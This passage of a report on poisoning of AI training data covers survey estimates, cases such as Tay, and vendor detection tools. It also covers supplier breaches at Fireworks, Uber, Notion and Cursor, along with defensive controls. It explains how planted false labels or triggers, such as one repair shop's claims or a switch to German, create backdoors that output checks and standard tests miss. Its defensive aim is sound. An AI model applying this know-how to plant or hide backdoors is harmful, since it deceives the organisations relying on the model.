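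The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces UK data protection law. Its *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) records two fines under the main data protection law in the year to March 2025, and nine under separate rules on nuisance calls and messages. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Cyber enforcement* (2026) counts two fines under the main law in 2024 and six in 2025. Those two years cover the survey question's whole period. Foreign regulators or other British authorities may have fined some of the businesses, and several respondents may have worked for the same one, but it is very hard to see how these possibilities could account for more than 1,100 people.

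Comparisons with the previous year's survey are also doubtful. In 2024, 0% of respondents said that their business had avoided a fine. The share that required suppliers to comply with ISO 42001 rose from 1% to 28% in a year, and the share that called having too many IT tools a challenge rose from 1% to 35%. Changes in the questions or the sample seem more likely to explain these figures than changes in the businesses.

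A simple formula shows how much careless or mistaken answers could matter. If t is the share of businesses that knew of a real poisoning incident, r is the share of those that reported it, and f is the share of the others that reported one by mistake, then

reported share = t × r + (1 − t) × f

If nobody answered by mistake and every business that knew of an incident reported it, a result of 26% would mean that 26% had suffered poisoning. But the result would also be about 26% if only 1% had suffered poisoning and a quarter of the rest answered by mistake. An error rate that high is possible, since more than half of the British respondents appear to have answered the question about fines wrongly.

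The survey could also miss real cases, since a business with an undetected backdoor would answer no. The 26% figure is therefore weak evidence of the true rate, which could be higher or lower.

### Confirmed cases

Public cases would be better evidence than a survey if they included how the victim discovered the attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says joint reporting has confirmed that attackers are already poisoning AI training data. It also says research from 2025 found several victims, but it does not name any or describe an incident. If the joint reporting is the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, it adds little, because the agencies explain how attacks work and call them viable but do not identify a confirmed case either.

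A well-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Kakkad and colleagues report that Tay learned from its conversations, and that users who sent it abusive messages had it posting abuse within 24 hours. This attack came through user feedback and its result was public, so it is not evidence of how often someone plants a hidden behaviour in a company's private data.

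Carlini and colleagues looked directly for attacks on the image datasets they studied and found no sign of any. Ali and Case found malicious models, but these contained code that attacks the computer, which is different from poisoned training data.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about poisoning, so a shortage of named victims would not prove that attacks are rare. Experiments can't measure how many people have tried poisoning, and neither the IO survey nor the official guidance provides a sound estimate.

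### Which defences organisations use

The best evidence of defences in use comes from a few model developers that describe their own work. IBM and the Apertus team release models for others to build on, so they have a reason to show that they handle data carefully. Thomson Reuters published its report partly to explain a product. Their practices show what organisations with specialist staff can do, but developers that publish such details are probably more careful than most.

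An insurer or a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own staff has much less reason to describe its controls, and publishing them might help an attacker. Some of these organisations may have excellent defences that outsiders never hear about. Apart from its other problems, the IO survey can't show whether they do, because it was not limited to organisations that train models and its respondents reported general measures. For example, 80% said they had introduced stricter management of suppliers. The published results do not show whether anyone compares hashes before training or reviews changes to labels.

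A more useful survey would cover only organisations that had trained or adapted a model in the past year, and would include the people who prepare the data as well as the security team. It could ask whether the training system rejects unsigned data, who can change labels without approval, and when the organisation last traced a model back to its data sources. If respondents report suspected poisoning, the survey should ask what they found and how they ruled out an accident.

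Until someone collects such answers, public code and model repositories offer the closest view of ordinary practice, though what developers do publicly may differ from what companies do on their own servers. In the table, "unknown" means the surveys and studies discussed above do not measure the practice.

| Defence | Who recommends or requires it | Published use by model developers and platforms | Evidence from other organisations |
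|---|---|---|---|
| Approving data sources and recording provenance | NSA; Australian Cyber Security Centre; EU AI Act for high-risk systems | IBM reviews new datasets before use | Unknown |
| Hashes and signatures | NSA; Australian Cyber Security Centre | IBM signs Granite models | Nguyen and colleagues found no integrity checks among common code patterns in 817 public repositories that used flagged models |
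| AI bill of materials | Australian Cyber Security Centre | IBM has published part of one for Granite 4.0 | Unknown |
| Filtering out planted examples | NSA; Australian Cyber Security Centre | Apertus publishes its filters, but they target quality, toxicity and personal data | Unknown |
| Safe model file formats | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Hugging Face offers SafeTensors and scans uploaded files | 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories still contained pickle files in March 2025 |
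| Searching model weights for backdoors | Microsoft, which developed a scanner | Microsoft has published tests on research models | Unknown |
| Limiting who can change data | NSA | IBM restricts and logs access to its training data | Unknown |
| Testing each new model version | NSA; Australian Cyber Security Centre | OpenAI and Cursor describe tests before release | Unknown |

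## What security vendors sell and what is left to the organisation

IBM and the Apertus team have specialists who can build their own defences. Many organisations that fine-tune a model have no such specialists, and several hundred companies offer to sell them AI security products. The advertising makes these products hard to compare. The analyst firm Latio, in its *AI Security Market Report* (2025), blames a marketing frenzy funded by venture capital for widespread confusion about which problem each tool solves. Buyers can compare products more easily if they ask what each one inspects and trust the vendor's technical documentation more than its brochures.

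### What the products inspect

Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, sells a scanner for model files that it acquired with the start-up Protect AI in 2025. The company's *Understanding Model Security Rules* lists the scanner's checks, which cover code that runs when someone opens the file or uses the model, unfamiliar operations, and file formats, licences and publishers that the customer has not approved. One rule checks for a backdoor in the model's architecture, meaning a second path through the network that only certain inputs activate. This rule could miss a backdoor created by poisoned data, which does not need a second path, and none of the rules inspects the training data itself.

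The customer also has to adjust the rules. By default, the rule on storage locations approves anything in Amazon's or Google's cloud storage or on the local disk, so it rejects very little until the customer lists its own folders. Another rule can only block all unfamiliar operations or allow all of them. A team that needs one trusted custom operation therefore has to allow untrusted ones too, at least for that group of models.

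Microsoft offers a scanner for models stored in its Azure cloud. It reads many formats, including pickle and SafeTensors, but it runs once a week and can't scan files larger than 10 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, although developers usually split large models into smaller files. The weekly schedule is a bigger problem, because a malicious file could do damage days before the next scan. A team can avoid the wait with ModelAudit, one of the scanners that Ali and Case tested. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* describes it as a command that staff run themselves, with separate scanners for different file formats.

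Other products make an inventory of an organisation's AI systems. The network company Cisco sells one as part of its AI Defense package. According to Cisco's data sheet, updated in May 2026, the product finds models and agents in the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and shows which security controls each one has. This could help the insurer find a claims model that one department had trained without telling anyone. The insurer would still need its own lineage records to learn whether that model had used the supplier's tampered March delivery.

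AI Defense also checks prompts and outputs while people use a model, and blocks those that contain attacks, private information or harmful content. But if the insurer's poisoned model labels a doubtful claim "sound", this check won't block the answer, because both the prompt and the answer look normal.

Cisco simulates attacks on a model using more than 200 attack techniques and threat categories, including at least 45 ways of hijacking the model through its input. It advertises that this can reveal susceptibility to data poisoning. But there is no reason for a standard list of attacks to include the name of one repair shop, so these tests would probably not activate that backdoor.

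HiddenLayer sells a similar range of products and advertises that its platform requires no training data and does not expose customers' data. That might appeal to a hospital, but a product without access to the training data can't find false labels in it.

Products that scan stored data can examine training data, but they mostly look for private information. Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes* describes one that scans documents, spreadsheets and images, and can remove identifying details from plain text and redact images. Such scanning is useful before training, but it can miss a claim with a false label, because the claim may contain no private information.

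### How thin the market for training data is

Public lists of AI security products suggest that few of them inspect training data, although each list has gaps.

The security specialists Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain a catalogue of 239 products, sorted by the type of asset each one protects and the security task it performs. A product can have several entries if it covers more than one combination. Prompts and other data in use have 244 entries and models have 116, while training data is not among the four asset types, out of eight, with the most entries. Zeltser explains that training data is still data, so established data security companies such as BigID and Cyera cover it. Those companies specialise in finding sensitive data and controlling who can reach it, which is a different task from checking whether labels are correct.

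The catalogue doesn't prove that training data has the least coverage. The entries for the three most common tasks add up to 816 and those for the four best-covered assets add up to 714, so at least 102 entries must belong to the other four assets. Some of those could be for training data.

Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025, October 2026 version) sorts 457 vendors into 14 overlapping categories, none of them for training data. It lists 233 vendors that protect models in use, 94 that simulate attacks and 57 that secure the models themselves. Prompt Security sells protection for AI in use and its map focuses on agents, so the map may omit some companies that work on training data.

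The commercial directory CybersecTools has a category for protection against data poisoning, which contains four of the directory's 347 AI security tools. Only one of the four, a service that cleans code datasets, clearly works on training data. The others read documents or control how employees use AI tools.

That category is also incomplete. CybersecTools' *Hardshell* describes a product for protecting training data from poisoning and leaks, and mentions two more that check image datasets or audit training data. That brings the directory's relevant products to at least four, or just over 1% of the total.

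Of the product types described here, training data protection probably has the fewest products. There are also few products for use after an attack. Zeltser found nine that help an organisation respond to an attack on any kind of AI asset, and two that help it recover.

### Products that claim to find poisoned data

Some vendors advertise more than they document. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security* (2025) says the company's model scanner will identify "poisoned data" before deployment, but the scanner's published rules include no check for it. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* lists hidden backdoors among the threats covered, but the only documented backdoor rule is for the model's architecture. The company may have checks it does not describe, and a buyer should ask what they are.

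Cisco also promises to find poisoned data, using "proprietary scanning techniques" that it does not explain. Its data sheet mentions scanning datasets, but the list of what each package includes mentions only models and the servers that connect them to tools. The two basic packages do not include this scanning.

AIShield, a product from the engineering company Bosch, examines datasets. AIShield's *Poisoning Analysis* (2024) describes two scans of a dataset of 701 images. One marked 322 images (46%) as poisoned because they resembled images subtly altered to fool a model. The other found signs of a backdoor in two of the image categories. The report does not give the number of images that were actually poisoned, so it can't show how accurate the scans are. AIShield recommends rebuilding parts of the dataset from verified sources, which the customer would have to find.

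SonarSweep, from the code-analysis company Sonar, has a clearer method. Shaukat says in *Announcing SonarSweep* that the tool searches code datasets for more than 6,700 types of fault, repairs them automatically and removes poor code. Sonar fine-tuned models on original and cleaned data and tested them on over 4,442 Java assignments. The models fine-tuned on cleaned data produced up to 67% fewer security flaws and up to 42% fewer bugs. These are the best results from Sonar's own tests, so typical results may be lower.

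Sonar does not report testing SonarSweep on planted examples. SonarSweep would probably catch some planted code with known flaws, as Semgrep did in Improta's test, but it would have no basis for removing a malicious example whose code had no flaws. Sonar's *Improve training data quality for coding LLMs* still lists SonarSweep as an early-access product.

The most detailed public method is *Predictive Data Debugging* from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. It checks preference data, meaning pairs of better and worse answers, before training. The tool runs the dataset through a model whose internal activity Goodfire has already linked to recognisable concepts. It uses the concepts activated by the data to predict which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken, and traces each behaviour to the examples responsible. The team can then remove those examples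 or adjust the training. Goodfire reports that its predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9).

Goodfire tried this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Training on Dolci made models better at general tasks but more willing to answer harmful requests. The tool traced part of the problem to pairs in which the user presented a harmful request as fiction and the harmful answer was marked as preferred. After Goodfire corrected for these pairs, training improved performance by a similar amount without making the models less safe. Goodfire could only partly correct two other faults, invented web links and flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions.

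To test the tool on a known problem, Goodfire planted references to goblins in some of the answers. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including on unrelated subjects. The tool found the cause, and Goodfire removed the effect. This is encouraging, but a behaviour that appears in half of all responses is much easier to find than one that appears only with the name of one repair shop. Goodfire's summary gives no detection rate or false positive rate for the planted examples.

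The tool is in early access. Goodfire has not yet extended it beyond preference data to ordinary fine-tuning, which the insurer uses to train on its labelled claims. Ai2, the research institute that develops the Olmo models, has also described the method, but its account covers Goodfire's own tests.

*From Data to Behavior* reports that existing methods are poor at detecting unintended effects of training data before fine-tuning. To preview what the data might teach a model, it proposes averaging the model's internal representations of the data and adding this average to the base model's activity as it runs.

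| Product | What it inspects | Disclosed method for finding poison | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks' model scanner | Model files | None | None cited for poisoned data |
| Cisco AI Defense | Models and, according to Cisco, datasets | None | None cited for poisoned data |
| AIShield | Image datasets | Two scans, described briefly | One report without error rates |
| SonarSweep | Code datasets | Search for known faults | Sonar's own, without planted examples |
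| Goodfire's tool | Preference data | Analysis of a model's internal concepts | Goodfire's own, with planted goblins |

None of these companies cites an independent test of how well its product finds poisoned examples, but a buyer can run a small test itself. The insurer could copy 10,000 old claims, remove the personal details, and change the labels on 50 claims from one repair shop from "doubtful" to "sound". It would then ask the vendor for the 100 most suspicious claims. A random choice of 100 would include at least one of the 50 only about 40% of the time, so a tool that found even ten would be useful.

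### Free tools that organisations run themselves

NVIDIA's NeMo Curator and IBM's Data Prep Kit are open-source toolkits for preparing training data. Both can remove duplicates and filter text by language and quality. An organisation can run them on its own machines without sending the data to a vendor.

Ready-made filtering tools save a team from writing its own routine filters, but they still miss false labels. The team can add other steps, such as comparing labels across the repair shops that supply its data. It also has to choose the settings and check what each filter removes.

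Some free software does look for poisoned data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* points readers to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. Its detectors include activation clustering and spectral signatures, the two methods that did badly on code in Improta's test. The institute warns that a thorough analysis of millions of examples can take hours or days.

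### What training platforms check

A managed training platform can easily check whether a file has the right format and whether its contents break the platform's rules. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, for example, it said it would screen customers' training data for unsafe content. Such checks may not detect poisoned data, though an organisation using the platform might assume that they do.

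Souly and colleagues still planted their switch to German through OpenAI's service. An answer in German breaks no safety rule, and OpenAI could not know whether a customer wanted one. A platform would accept the insurer's false labels for the same reason.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a service for managing encryption keys and another for finding vulnerable software. In its advice on data poisoning, AWS tells customers to use such tools, define the limits of acceptable model behaviour and set up alerts for unexpected results, which leaves customers to decide what counts as unexpected.

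Customers also have to set up some of the logging. AWS's standard log records who started a training job, but it records changes to individual stored files only if the customer turns that setting on. Even a complete log shows only which account changed a label, so someone at the insurer has to judge whether the change was right.

Cloud companies generally describe security as a shared responsibility, in which they protect the underlying machines and services while customers protect what they put on them. A managed training platform takes on more of the work, so the division is less obvious. Before uploading any claims, the insurer should get written answers to a few questions:

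- Does the platform check the dataset's hash when it arrives and again just before training?
- Which of the platform's employees can change customers' data, settings or checkpoints?
- How long does the platform keep its logs, and can the customer export them?
- How quickly will it tell customers about a break-in?

The last question is a practical one, since Fireworks AI, the platform that Harvey used, has had breaches of its own.

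### What only the organisation knows

A model file that runs a system command is suspicious at any company, so a vendor can write one rule for all its customers. A shared rule may not catch a false label. For example, whether an insurance claim should be labelled "doubtful" may depend on what an investigator saw at the repair shop, and the only record of that may be in the insurer's own files. The Alan Turing Institute similarly says that it's hard to establish which examples are poisoned and which are merely unusual.

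The insurer also knows who should have written each record. Software can report that an account changed 25 labels, but a manager might know that the account's owner moved to another department in March and had no reason to work on claims. If the insurer keeps its permissions up to date, software can block that employee automatically, though someone still has to record the move.

Finally, the insurer knows which mistakes would hurt it most. A model that accepts every claim from one shop could cost it a lot of money. A hospital might worry most about a model that always recommends the same drug, and a law firm about one that overlooks a certain clause. A vendor can supply testing software, but its standard tests won't cover these cases, so the organisation has to describe them.

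### The case for buying

Vendors see far more attacks than any single customer does. Cisco scans public model files through a partnership with Hugging Face and updates its product with findings from its own threat researchers. An insurer that downloads three models a year could never collect that much information. This is a strong reason to buy a file scanner, because attackers can use the same malicious code against many companies. It is a weaker reason to buy a tool that detects poisoned insurance claims, because an attacker would design those for one company's data and the vendor may never have seen anything like them.

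Small teams also lack time and skills. Shaukat says that companies hire hundreds or thousands of contract developers to check code for training, which only the largest companies can afford. He sells an alternative, but he is right that a team of three can't read 100,000 examples. Interviews by Kumar and colleagues suggest that the necessary skills are often missing.

Home-made controls may also go untested. Suppose an engineer writes a script that compares hashes before training, and a colleague later renames the data folder. If the script finds no files and so reports no mismatches, the team could believe for months that its data is safe. With a commercial product, another customer might find such a fault first. But customers are much less likely to notice missed attacks, so a product's popularity is weak evidence of how well it detects poison. The insurer can test both kinds of control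 by planting harmless examples and altered files.

It makes sense for most organisations to buy or download tools for scanning model files, finding passwords, signing data and storing logs, because these tasks are much the same everywhere. They should approve label changes and design release tests themselves. A consultant can help with either task, but only by working with people who know the data.

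### Palo Alto Networks moves into training

Large security companies are buying smaller AI security vendors. Prompt Security's map includes 36 vendors that have been acquired, 19 of them in 2026. Palo Alto Networks is one of the most active buyers, and it now plans to own a platform that trains customers' models.

Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced in April 2025 that it was buying Protect AI, the company whose database of unsafe models Nguyen and colleagues used. According to SecurityInfoWatch, it planned to add Protect AI's technology to a new platform, Prisma AIRS, that would offer model scanning, risk assessment and protection for models and agents in use. The company confirmed in July that the deal was complete (Palo Alto Networks, *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle*, 2025). Customers can now buy the model scanner, and its documentation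 is public. Palo Alto Networks did not promise a tool for checking training data in either announcement.

On 18 November 2026, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in shares. ITPro's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Applied Compute in hybrid AI push* reports that former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2025 to help businesses train open-weight models on their own data. It already has a platform, AC2. Earlier in November, investors had valued the company at $3.25 billion, and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million. In CIOL's *Palo Alto Networks Bets $4.5 Billion On Applied Compute*, Applied Compute's chief executive, Yash Patil, says customers will continue to own and control their models after the sale.

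The combined product doesn't exist yet. Palo Alto Networks promises that customers will be able to train, adapt and run open-weight models "with security built in", either in the public cloud or in environments they control, but its announcement does not specify any checks on training data. The deal still needs regulatory approval, and the company expects to complete it in its third fiscal quarter (February to April 2027). In the announcement, the company also advises customers to base their purchases on features that are already available.

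Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, said that his company's security team had assessed Applied Compute and confirmed its "strong security foundations". That is better than no assessment, but it is not independent, because Palo Alto Networks is the buyer. Asianet Newsable's *PANW Stock Surges 8% Overnight* reports that Arora also told investors that organisations want to keep their proprietary data in-house and under their control. A version of the platform that ran entirely on a customer's own systems could help with this if the customer also controlled access to the data.

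A combined platform could close gaps between separate products. It could check a dataset's hash on arrival, scan the base model, log the training run and test the result without any files leaving the system. But the vendor would be training the model and checking its own work, and an intruder might be able to reach the data, the training system and the logs at once. A customer could reduce these risks by keeping its own signed copy of the data, exporting the logs and running its own release tests.

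### In-house controls and products at each step

| Step | In-house control | Available product | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base model | Approve publishers, verify signatures and record the exact version | File scanners from Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft; ModelAudit | Backdoors learned from the developer's data |
| Collecting data | Approve sources; hash and sign each delivery | Scanners for private information, such as Google Cloud's | Data that was already false when it arrived |
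| Labelling and writing examples | Have a second person approve changes; label a sample twice | Goodfire's tool for preference data (early access) | False labels on real records |
| Cleaning | Compare labels across groups and check samples by hand | NeMo Curator; Data Prep Kit; SonarSweep for code (early access) | Planted examples that look normal |
| Training | Accept only signed data; use separate accounts and protected logs | Cloud encryption and logging; managed training platforms | Misuse by people with permission, including the platform's staff |
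| Testing before release | Test the most harmful mistakes and compare with the last version | Simulated attacks from Cisco and HiddenLayer | Triggers that nobody thought to test |
| Use | Review decisions by group, such as repair shop | Checks on prompts and outputs from Cisco and HiddenLayer | Harmful answers that look normal |
| Retraining on feedback | Quarantine new feedback and limit each user's share | No dedicated product among those described here | Many accounts that each give a few plausible ratings |
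| Recovery | Keep dataset versions, checkpoints and an earlier model | Two products in Zeltser's catalogue, for AI assets in general | Finding every dataset and model that the bad data reached |

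## Breaches at outside training and data suppliers

Fireworks AI, the managed training platform that Harvey used for Tenet, had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, an intruder used the company's internal credentials. In the second, on 24 October, an intruder got in through an outside cloud provider. Press reports often confuse the two, partly because Fireworks described both in one update on 9 November.

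### Misuse of internal credentials

A training or evaluation job often needs keys to other services, for example to fetch data from the customer's own storage. Fireworks' customers can store these keys on its platform. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) says Fireworks first reported that the intruder had reached keys stored for evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that Fireworks notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th.

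At that point Fireworks had found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. A month later it issued a correction, which TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes. The correction added account and billing information to the list and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". A customer that relied on the first bulletin could have replaced its keys in October and not known until November that its training data might have been taken too.

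The largest known loss was Uber's. On 7 October the intruder used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of driving licences and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses and dates of birth. Fireworks told Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connection. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* reports that Uber established on 13 October that the files included drivers' personal data. Uber's notices to drivers are dated 10 November. TechCrunch first counted several thousand people in three states, but Uber later gave Oregon's attorney general a total of 149,346, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

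### Entry through a cloud provider

Fireworks kept some research and development machines at an outside cloud provider, which had its own security incident on 23 October. According to Fireworks' account, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the intruder reached these machines through the provider on 24 October and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day.

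The second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg attributes the stolen datasets and incomplete models to the first breach. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, attributes the wider loss of customer data to the second. It is therefore less certain which data was taken in each breach than when the breaches happened.

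Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort conversations with its AI assistant by type. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives Notion's timeline. On 2 November, nine days after the second breach, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which looked like synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted all its data there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed a set of affected files that included real chat transcripts. Notion contacted the affected customers on 9 November.

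ITPro links Notion's loss to the first breach. TechCrunch links it to the cloud provider, according to UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, and the dates on which Fireworks notified Notion fit TechCrunch's account better.

### How a stolen key led to tampered software

Cursor, the AI code editor that retrains its Composer model on users' behaviour, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies shared. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the company's own breach to an intruder who obtained this key. It is unclear which of the two Fireworks breaches exposed the key.

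The storage held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains that they came from users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy setting, so Cursor could use the records for training. Some still contained working keys and passwords. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the intruder used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. On 29 October, the intruder used one of these to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users received it.

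| Customer | What the intruder took | Which breach | When Fireworks told the customer | When the customer told its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Licence images and personal details of drivers | First | 9 October | 10 November |
| Notion | Chat transcripts from under 1% of workspaces | Probably the second | 2 November, with corrections on 6 and 8 November | 9 November |
| Cursor | Coding sessions of under 0.05% of users, some with credentials | Unclear | Unclear | 29 October (extension); 13 November (fuller account) |

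David points out that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three cases. These reports mention Harvey only as a Fireworks customer.

### Why Uber's alerts did not fire

According to the filing that ITPro quotes, the drivers' data was in a separate cloud storage environment that Uber had set up for its supplier's work. Some reports describe the data less specifically, as stored at Fireworks. Uber's own security team oversaw the environment with alerts turned on, but the intruder used valid credentials and the normal routes for data between the two companies, so nothing triggered an alert.

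Alerts usually flag unusual activity, such as an unknown account or a series of failed logins. If an intruder uses a supplier's account to read files that the account has permission to read, the log looks the same as when the supplier reads them.

A customer can make misuse easier to spot by restricting the supplier's access. Suppose the insurer's training platform needs the claims data for six hours a month. If the key works only during those hours, it is useless for more than 99% of the month, and any attempt to use it then can trigger an alert. A daily limit on the number of files would suit a supplier that processes a steady stream of new documents, but not a training job, which has to read the whole dataset. Neither limit would stop an intruder inside the supplier's systems while a genuine job is running.

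### What customers can do beforehand

The surest protection against a breach at a supplier is to send the supplier less data. Harvey trained Tenet without customer data, so someone who stole the training set would not have obtained clients' documents. The insurer could send only the description of the damage, the repair estimate and the label, and keep names, addresses and policy numbers on its own systems.

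Removing personal details helps less when people can type whatever they like. Notion says the stolen transcripts weren't labelled with their author or workspace. But users may have pasted passwords or company documents into the chats, and Notion later had to cancel access keys it found in them. In Cursor's case, scanning the sessions for credentials and removing them before sharing might have prevented everything that followed the first theft.

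Deleting data after training limits how much a thief can find. If the insurer uploads a new dataset every month and deletes it when training ends, a break-in exposes at most one month's upload instead of several years' worth. Cursor's shared storage still held sessions from the previous year.

A contract doesn't guarantee that a supplier will delete a customer's data. Fireworks had agreed not to keep Notion's data, according to Infobae, but HeadTopics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク* reports that the Fireworks service Notion used had kept it. Fireworks found no impact on its services for running models or on two other products, which keep no data by default, but it has not explained how this fits with Notion's account. A customer can ask the platform for a list of stored files after each job, though the list may omit backups and copies on development machines.

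A customer can also hold its own encryption keys. The platform stores only encrypted files and needs approval from the customer's key service to decrypt them. This protects copied disks and backups, and the customer can end access by refusing further requests. It does much less against an intruder who uses the supplier's own account, which has permission to decrypt. The training software also has to read the data unencrypted, and refusing later requests does not recover data that has already been copied.

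David advises customers to give each supplier key the narrowest possible permissions and to accept it only from known network addresses. They should also practise cutting a supplier off quickly, because thieves test stolen keys almost at once. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two cases that the security company Wiz traced. In both, someone tried the stolen keys within 30 minutes, but heavy use began only four to seven days later. Fireworks sent its first notices within three days of discovery, which would have left customers some time to cancel keys before anyone resold them. The notices came too late for Uber, because the intruder had copied its data the day after discovery.

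### Did anyone alter data or models?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported altered training data or model weights in either Fireworks breach. Fireworks attributes the activity to criminals who sell stolen access to language models. Such a group has little to gain from changing how an insurer's model judges claims.

That is somewhat reassuring, but the public statements mostly cover what the intruder accessed, not whether anything was changed. Cursor's case is the clearest, because the shared storage was read-only and so the stolen key could not alter the coding sessions in it. The public accounts do not establish whether the intruder could also write to the datasets and incomplete models. The malicious extension shows that a theft can lead to tampering within weeks, although the tampering here affected software, not training data.

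A customer that trained on the platform can check for itself:

1. Save the platform's copy of the dataset, the settings and the model files before deleting anything.
2. Compare the dataset's hash with the signed fingerprint on its own systems.
3. Compare each model file with the hash recorded when training ended.
4. Look for jobs, base models or settings in the platform's log that nobody at the company chose.
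5. Retrain any doubtful model elsewhere from the clean dataset, and compare the two models' results by group, such as repair shop.

Notion deleted its data within a day, which was sensible for chat transcripts. A company that trains a model there would need to make the comparison before deleting its data, because deletion would destroy the evidence. After the breaches, Fireworks also temporarily turned off self-service uploads and downloads for some kinds of training, according to 杨. A customer without its own copy would have had to ask Fireworks for the files.

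The hashes would still match if an intruder added false claims to the data just before a training run and removed them afterwards, or changed the weights before the run ended. The customer therefore also needs to know which runs may have been tampered with. Fireworks has observed no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, but it has not explained how or when the intruder first got the internal credentials.

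### Scale AI and Hugging Face

Scale AI pays people to write and label training data for AI developers. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project documents, for customers including Meta, Google and xAI, in online files that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Nobody reported that an outsider had done so. A customer can guard against altered labelling instructions by keeping its own signed copy of them and comparing the finished labels with a sample labelled by its own staff.

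The incident at Hugging Face could have affected far more organisations, because so many download models and datasets from its site. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets, and was still assessing whether the incident affected partners' or customers' data.

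The company is well placed to judge this, but users can also check part of it. A team that recorded a model's hash before July can download the same version again and compare the hashes. If a team first downloaded the model later, it needs a signature or hash that the developer published somewhere other than Hugging Face.

### A shared target or one's own systems

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to Bloomberg. An intruder who breaks into such a platform can reach many companies' data with one attack. Wiz found that at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications reported incidents between October and early November. It found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group, so attackers seem to target the platforms for what they hold, especially customers' keys.

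An organisation that trains on its own machines avoids the risk of a training supplier's credentials being compromised, but it has to do the supplier's security work itself. Fireworks detected its second intrusion on the day it happened and brought in outside investigators. A team of three might struggle to do the same. Large companies with their own training systems also make basic mistakes. At xAI, a leaked key kept working for two months. Many organisations that train "in-house" also rent their machines, and Fireworks' second breach began at a company that rented machines to it.

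These cases can't show which arrangement is safer. Platforms usually have to tell their customers about a breach, while a company that loses its own training data may not have to tell anyone if the data contains no personal details. No one publishes how many organisations use each arrangement either, so their breach rates can't be compared.

The choice can differ between datasets. The insurer might remove names from repair estimates and send them to a platform, but use medical reports for training only on machines it controls. This protects only against theft, because a false label in the anonymous estimates would do as much damage as one in the medical reports.
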